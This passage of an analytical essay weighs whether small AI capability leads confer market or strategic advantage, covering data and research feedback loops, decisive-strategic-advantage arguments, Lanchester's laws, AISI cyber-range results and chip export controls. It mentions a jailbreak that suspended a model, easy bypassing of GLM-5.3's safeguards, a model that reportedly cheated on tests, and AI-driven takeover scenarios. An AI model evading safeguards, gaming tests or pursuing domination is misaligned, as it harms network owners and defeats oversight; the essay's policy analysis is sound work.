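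In one economic model, use of a developer's AI adds to its stock of data, and old data gradually lose their value. If the gain from extra data outweighs the forces that shrink a lead, any small lead grows until one company has almost the whole market. Otherwise, the lead fades and several companies survive.

That general conclusion is plausible, but their formula for the threshold is not reliable. It says that one company takes over if

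(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Q is use, D is the stock of data, η is how much data each unit of use adds, and μ is how fast data lose value. N is the number of developers, and γ(1 − α) measures how much data help improve a model. When the stock of data is steady, gains equal losses, so the first fraction is 1. With Zhang and Zhang's own values, the left side is then about 1.6 and δ₂ is 0.6, so one company should take over. Yet they describe these values as safely below the threshold. They also treat δ₂ as a force that keeps developers close together, although in their depreciation formula it hurts those already behind.

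In a simulation by Zhang and Zhang, one of four developers gets a permanent 50% increase in research investment while the other three don't change their spending policies. That developer takes nearly the whole market within five years, but its spending advantage is large and lasting, so we can learn little from this about small leads. Zhang and Zhang chose some of the model's values and adjusted others to fit rough features of the industry, so the result follows from their assumptions and isn't evidence about real companies.

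The index's history gives little support for a data loop strong enough to produce a monopoly. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a very large audience, yet Anthropic or Google overtook it five times between February 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI regained the lead after the first four times. That would fit a weaker data loop, but greater spending on compute or better research could also explain it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

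AI models now help write the code and run the experiments that lead to better models. If a better model makes its developer's researchers more productive, the developer may improve its models faster than its rivals do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this effect is strong enough to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which capabilities grow faster and faster even without more researchers or chips.

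Their calculation multiplies three responses:

- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1%, allowing for the fact that new ideas get harder to find
- how much AI capability adds to research effort
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger.

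The same threshold determines whether a lead lasts. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips, but one has better algorithms and keeps them secret. Above the threshold, the leader also improves faster, so its lead grows. Below it, the follower improves faster and gradually catches up.

Even below the threshold, the loop can speed up progress a lot. An actual figure of 9% against a required 15% gives a feedback strength of 0.6. If that strength stayed constant for long enough, algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without the feedback, since 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Every developer with a similar model would benefit, so faster progress across the industry wouldn't necessarily give one company a bigger lead.

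The effect of a single lead is modest. If each point speeds up research by 9%, a developer three points ahead would do research about 30% faster. The frontier normally rises by about 1.9 points in seven weeks. If all of that progress came from research, the developer would extend its lead by roughly another half point in that time. It would gain less if the rival could buy access to the same model and use it for its own research.

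### Loops that run out or combine

Research could speed up temporarily and then slow down, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units of compute to 55. Removing it completely would still leave 50, so overall efficiency can't more than double.

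Experiments may also limit the gain, because even very good AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI suggests twice as many ideas but the company can't test more than before, progress may hardly speed up.

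AI may also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful to customers. A developer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it is harder to check whether a model gives good business advice. A company could then build a large lead in research software but earn little extra revenue from it.

Feedback loops can also add up. In the fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself if three contributions total more than 1: research done by AI, income spent on training compute and data, and income spent on compute for research. If research done by AI contributed 0.6, the other two would need to add only just over 0.4. If b were 0.25, spending on training compute would contribute 0.25. The rest depends on quantities nobody has measured well, and income takes longer to have an effect because companies need time to build data centres.

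The 9% estimate is also rough. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference compute companies use for research. They cite estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to tenfold a year. Faster algorithmic progress for the same growth in research effort would lower the 15% requirement.

AI companies describe increasingly independent work by their models. Anthropic says one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. By its account, the model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a version that starts up on a laptop. This is Anthropic's own account, and building a program with known requirements is different from deciding which research idea to pursue. In a system card, a report published with a new model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A smaller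 speed-up would fit both accounts.

### What wears a lead away

Rivals can copy a good idea without repeating all the work behind it. Once one developer has shown that a method works, others know what to try. Researchers who change jobs may also know which experiments failed and which succeeded, and so save their new employer months of work.

Public improvements in algorithms and hardware help followers too. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed models in less than a year. Their theorem on converging measures relies on some of this progress reaching followers.

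Estimates of algorithmic progress indicate how long one model's advantage lasts. If methods become three times as efficient each year and everyone can use them, a developer with half the leader's compute needs 7.6 months to reach the leader's current level. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it needs 3.6 months. By then the leader has probably improved too, so the follower would still be behind.

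A rival can also train a model on the leader's answers, a method called *distillation*. Customers need to see those answers, so a company that sells access to its best model also gives rivals training material. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 for requests related to distillation, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a request triggers a filter, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this affects fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found a rate of about 8% in its tests. The filters suggest Anthropic takes copying seriously, but they also give some paying customers a weaker model than the one they chose.

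### When the leader can't sell its model

A company earns no premium from customers on a model it can't sell. Fable 5 was suspended in June and stayed off the market for almost three weeks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, attributes the suspension to a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). At the invented premium of $10 billion a year, 19 days without sales would cost about $0.5 billion, nearly two fifths of the income from a seven-week lead.

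Companies also delay their own releases, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026. A delay gives rivals time to catch up before the model earns anything, and it postpones the data customers would provide. But the developer may still be able to use the model for its own research, unless safety problems prevent that too, and rivals can't train on the model's answers until it is released.

The published index can't show how far ahead an unreleased model is. A company that looks level with its rivals may be using a better model internally, and one that takes first place may be releasing a model that a rival privately matched months earlier. Estimates based on release dates measure how long one company sold a better model than any other, which is the period that matters for a price premium.

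## Does a small capability margin give a company or a state a strategic advantage?

A lead has *strategic value* if it lets its holder change what rivals can do. A company might decide who gets access to something no competitor offers, and a state might be able to disable a rival's defences. Income doesn't determine this value, since a model can earn billions without providing any of it, or provide a great deal without ever being sold.

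### How large a lead would be decisive?

The most extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for technological and other advantages large enough to let one actor achieve "complete world domination". An actor that could dominate the world has this advantage even if it never tries to. Bostrom thought a single project might gain it through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up.

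A common objection is that AI will improve gradually and in many places at once, so the leader will always have rivals close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a modest lead could be decisive even then:

- Several times in the past 300 years, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910.
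- If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years will be worth as much as 30 years was then.
- Technology projects often have leads of that length. The leading project can keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish, so it doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in this way at 30% or more. He admits that the historical part of his argument is rough. An army sent back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel and spare parts, because the trade that supplied it wouldn't exist yet.

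Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a follower discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the follower lacks, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower needs only 0.3 years to find those 300 ideas. The lead needed for domination has also shrunk, from 30 years to 3, but the leader still has only a tenth of it:

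| | Leader's actual lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before progress speeds up | 3 years | 30 years |
| Ten times as fast, with nearly all new ideas public | about 0.3 years | 3 years |
| Ten times as fast, with every project relying on its own secret ideas | 3 years | 3 years |

In the last row, the follower speeds up three years after the leader, so the gap in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. His original argument therefore works only if much of the world's progress happens inside the leading project. He suggests that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough, but gives no calculation.

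Recent leads fall short of Kokotajlo's requirement. The median company lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 11 weeks, or 0.2 years. Even OpenAI's longest lead, about 0.6 years, would be decisive on his scale only if progress were already about 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

Rivals could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that sharing secret research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a small number of talented people talking to each other. This reply is weaker if progress depends more on compute, because rivals could then pool their chips without sharing many secrets. A leading company that keeps its best work secret instead of selling it also gives up income it could have spent on the next model.

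States can bear that cost more easily than companies because they can fund a project from taxes. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo had adopted for the sake of argument, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control of one from within, for example by lobbying with the help of AI. So far, governments have mostly been the ones exerting control, as when a US directive suspended Claude Fable 5.

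### Where numbers make up for quality

Most conflicts are about much less than world domination, and how much a small margin helps in them depends on how the two sides fight. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Let the two sides have A and B units, and let each unit destroy enemy units at a rate of a or b. Losses then follow

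dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

From these equations, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of

quality × (number of units)²

wins if both fight to the end. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side whose units are 10% better therefore loses its advantage if the enemy has about 5% more of them, since the square root of 1.1 is 1.049.

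| Quality advantage | Extra units the other side needs to draw level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 19% (twice the compute, with a value exponent of 0.25) | 9% |
| 41% (twice the compute, with a value exponent of 0.5) | 19% |
| 100% | 41% |

With equal numbers, a 10% edge in quality is enough to win. But if each side starts with 1,000 units, the winner has only about 300 left, so it may not be able to do much with its victory.

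Under the law, a side gains more by using extra compute to run more copies of its model than by training a better one. If two states fight with AI-controlled drones and each has enough airframes, a state that uses twice the compute to fly twice as many drones quadruples its fighting strength. Doubling the training compute instead would add only 19% or 41%, depending on which exponent in the table is used.

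If units can fight only one opponent at a time, as in a narrow pass, strength is quality multiplied by numbers, so the other side needs 10% more units to offset a 10% edge in quality. Real battles also depend on terrain, supplies and luck. But in the model, with or without this restriction, a rival can match slightly better units by building slightly more of them.

### Where one weakness is enough

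Running more copies of a model helps much less against an opponent who needs to succeed only once. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The defender's model finds 98 of them, and the defender fixes those 98. The attacker's model finds the same 98 and one more. That margin of one flaw decides the contest, because it gives the attacker a way in that the defender's model missed. Running a thousand more copies of the defender's model wouldn't help if they all missed the same flaw.

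The example depends on the two models finding the same flaws. If each model finds flaws at random, the defender still misses two. An attacker whose weaker model finds only 97% of flaws would then find at least one of those two 99.9% of the time. So a small lead is decisive only where the better model can find everything the weaker one can and a little more. Otherwise attackers can get in without any lead, and the defender's main problem is the number of flaws.

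An attack also loses its surprise once victims notice it. They can then close the way in and warn others, so an attacker may be able to use a newly found flaw only a few times. The attacker needs a lead at the time of the attack but doesn't have to keep it for years.

### Attacks that models can finish

Cyber operations offer the best evidence on whether small differences between models can produce large differences in what they achieve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after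 Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later ran the same test on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives results for the leading US models of the time:

| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Finished |
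|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | never |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Mythos Preview got 38% further than Opus 4.6 on average, but its advantage to an attacker was much larger. An attacker who stops halfway may control a few machines without reaching the files or systems they were targeting. The failed attempt may also alert the defenders. If a finished operation is worth $1 million and an unfinished one is worth nothing, an attempt with Mythos Preview is worth $300,000 on average and one with Opus 4.6 is worth nothing. Some real operations yield useful information partway through, which would make the difference smaller.

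These results fit the simple formula for long tasks only loosely. If the chance of success were the same at each step and every run ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of runs, and one averaging 22 steps would finish about 46%. Both models finished less often. Ten runs are too few to rule the formula out, but some steps are probably much harder than others. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Being slightly more reliable helps a model little at a step like that, but a model with the missing skill can go on to the later steps.

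Mythos Preview is also a poor example of a *small* margin, because AISI calls its gain one of the largest it has seen since testing began. With only ten runs, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 were much closer, averaging 17 and 16 steps. Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did, but that difference could easily be chance.

A better example is Kimi K3's result in a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. A model got the highest mark for a flaw if it could use the flaw to run any program on the target. The leading US models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did it for none. Yet Kimi K3 is about four points behind Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US models in the cyber test may not have been those two, but a modest gap in general capability can go with a much larger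 gap in a particular skill.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer, failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for the newer Astra and 11 of 11 for the older.

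The same two generations look much closer on other tests. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30% on the medium ones and from 17 to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. The same improvement in capability can therefore make no difference, double the success rate or turn constant failure into constant success, depending on how hard the target is.

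Once a model always succeeds, a further lead makes it faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference could decide whether an attack finishes before anyone responds if the security team checks its alerts once a day, though it hardly matters on a network that nobody is watching.

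Zero Energy had no such team. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

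### Can defenders cancel the lead?

The organisation that develops the better model can let defenders use it first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic could therefore choose whose systems would be safer before attackers had a similar model, a form of strategic power that doesn't appear in its revenue.

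Defenders have time to prepare until rivals catch up. In its first public estimate of the lag, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. The 4-month figure comes from narrow tasks that test one skill at a time, and the 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where AISI considers its evidence weaker. For models released in most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

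A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. In February 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so AISI avoided predicting how soon open-weight models would match them.

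They came fairly close within five months. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that GLM-5.3, released in September by the Chinese company Z.ai, is similarly good at building complete attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting Z.ai's unrestricted models as dangerous, but independent tests also found a large gain. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

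Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. The fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this doesn't need the best model, because the defenders' better model has already found the flaw. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours.

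A lead in cyber capability is therefore most valuable against organisations that are slow to install fixes, and least valuable against a rival that uses the same model on its own systems. Access is unequal even when anyone can buy a model, because the public version refuses advanced requests. A government that can use the model without those limits is further ahead of other users than the release date suggests. Open-weight models narrow that gap. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

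### National power and wide adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from new technologies mainly by spreading them through their economies. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes the American rise largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer chips, but the United States used computers in more of its economy.

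A small capability margin looks unimportant next to a large difference in adoption. If one country's models are 10% more useful but only 30% of its firms use them, a rival with 60% adoption gets about 1.8 times as much benefit. The number of people who know how to fit AI into a hospital or a factory may matter more than which company leads a capability index.

But Ding's cases are about economic growth over decades, and some kinds of power need very little adoption. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, although, as Kokotajlo notes, Soviet spies were working inside the Manhattan Project. The bomb changed what other governments could do even though American farms and factories hadn't adopted nuclear technology. An intelligence agency with a few hundred staff and a slightly better model might similarly gain access to a rival's secrets. Such an advantage has limits, though,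 since even a monopoly on atomic bombs didn't let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly even when models improve fast. A model that scores well on a medical exam can't treat anyone until a hospital gives it access to patients' records, doctors learn when to trust it and regulators approve its use. On this view, a three-point lead in capability matters much less than differences in how well organisations use AI.

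Cyber attacks are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An attacker doesn't need the victim to reorganise its work, obtain approval or train its staff, and the model acts directly on the systems it breaks into. On Zero Energy, gaining control of the network took 15 hours and $168. Turning that control into lasting power is harder, because someone has to know which stolen files matter, and an organisation with good backups can recover from damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for most economic uses of AI but weaker for a first strike.

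### What can export controls preserve?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to keep a lead in AI. On 16 November 2026 it extended these controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Until then, a Chinese developer could rent chips in a third country without importing any. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to ensure that existing limits "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

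The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take more than two years to do the amount of computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022. Linked data centres count together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such companies. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences for the chips themselves, with an exception for US companies.

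#### A lasting margin

The Associated Press article *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes a Trump administration rule as a step to limit China's use of US chips to train its best models. If returns to compute are logarithmic, such a limit can preserve a US lead for as long as the compute ratio lasts. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. On the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from Llama models, that ratio is worth about seven months of progress.

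Epoch AI also measured an average Chinese lag of seven months, but the agreement may be partly luck. Many companies share each country's total and use much of it to run models, and the 10% leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the controls stopped China from adding any chips and the American total grew 2.5-fold a year, about the rate at which new capacity is growing worldwide, the ratio would reach 18 to 1 after a year. That would add only about three months to the lag. If China instead makes enough chips of its own, the ratio and the lag will both shrink.

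#### A delay

The controls were already in force when AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Chinese developers can still use public research, train on the answers of American models and make better use of the chips they have. The lower estimate counts against the idea that the controls have produced a widening lead in cyber capability, though it doesn't prove that they failed, because the lag might have been even shorter without them.

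With a constant seven-month lag, the United States always has the better model, but China gains each ability seven months later. The value of this lead depends on the ability. A model that can translate diplomatic messages is about as useful seven months late, but one that can find a flaw nobody else knows about may be useless by then, because the leader has used the time to fix its own systems. Fogelson and colleagues note that measures showing a closing gap and measures showing a persistent one may call for opposite policies. If a capability spreads, regulation may need many developers to comply, but if the gap persists, a few wealthy developers will have the most capable models.

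#### Fewer copies

The largest effect of the controls may be to limit how much AI a rival can use. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times the chips, it can run about seven times as many copies. In a battle that followed Lanchester's square law, seven times as many units would give 49 times the fighting strength, more than any plausible margin in quality could offset. A country short of chips would also have fewer agents to do research or help its companies, which, according to Ding's account, would hold back its economy more than a slightly weaker model would.

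A shortage of chips would do much less to prevent cyber attacks. A run of the length that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on Zero Energy costs $168, so $1 million buys almost 6,000 of them. Open-weight models are cheaper still. AISI's 100-million-token runs on The Last Ones cost about $46 each with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. A state with a few hundred chips could therefore attack thousands of networks once it had a capable enough model. Chip controls can delay it in training such a model, but they can't stop it from downloading one that somebody else has released.
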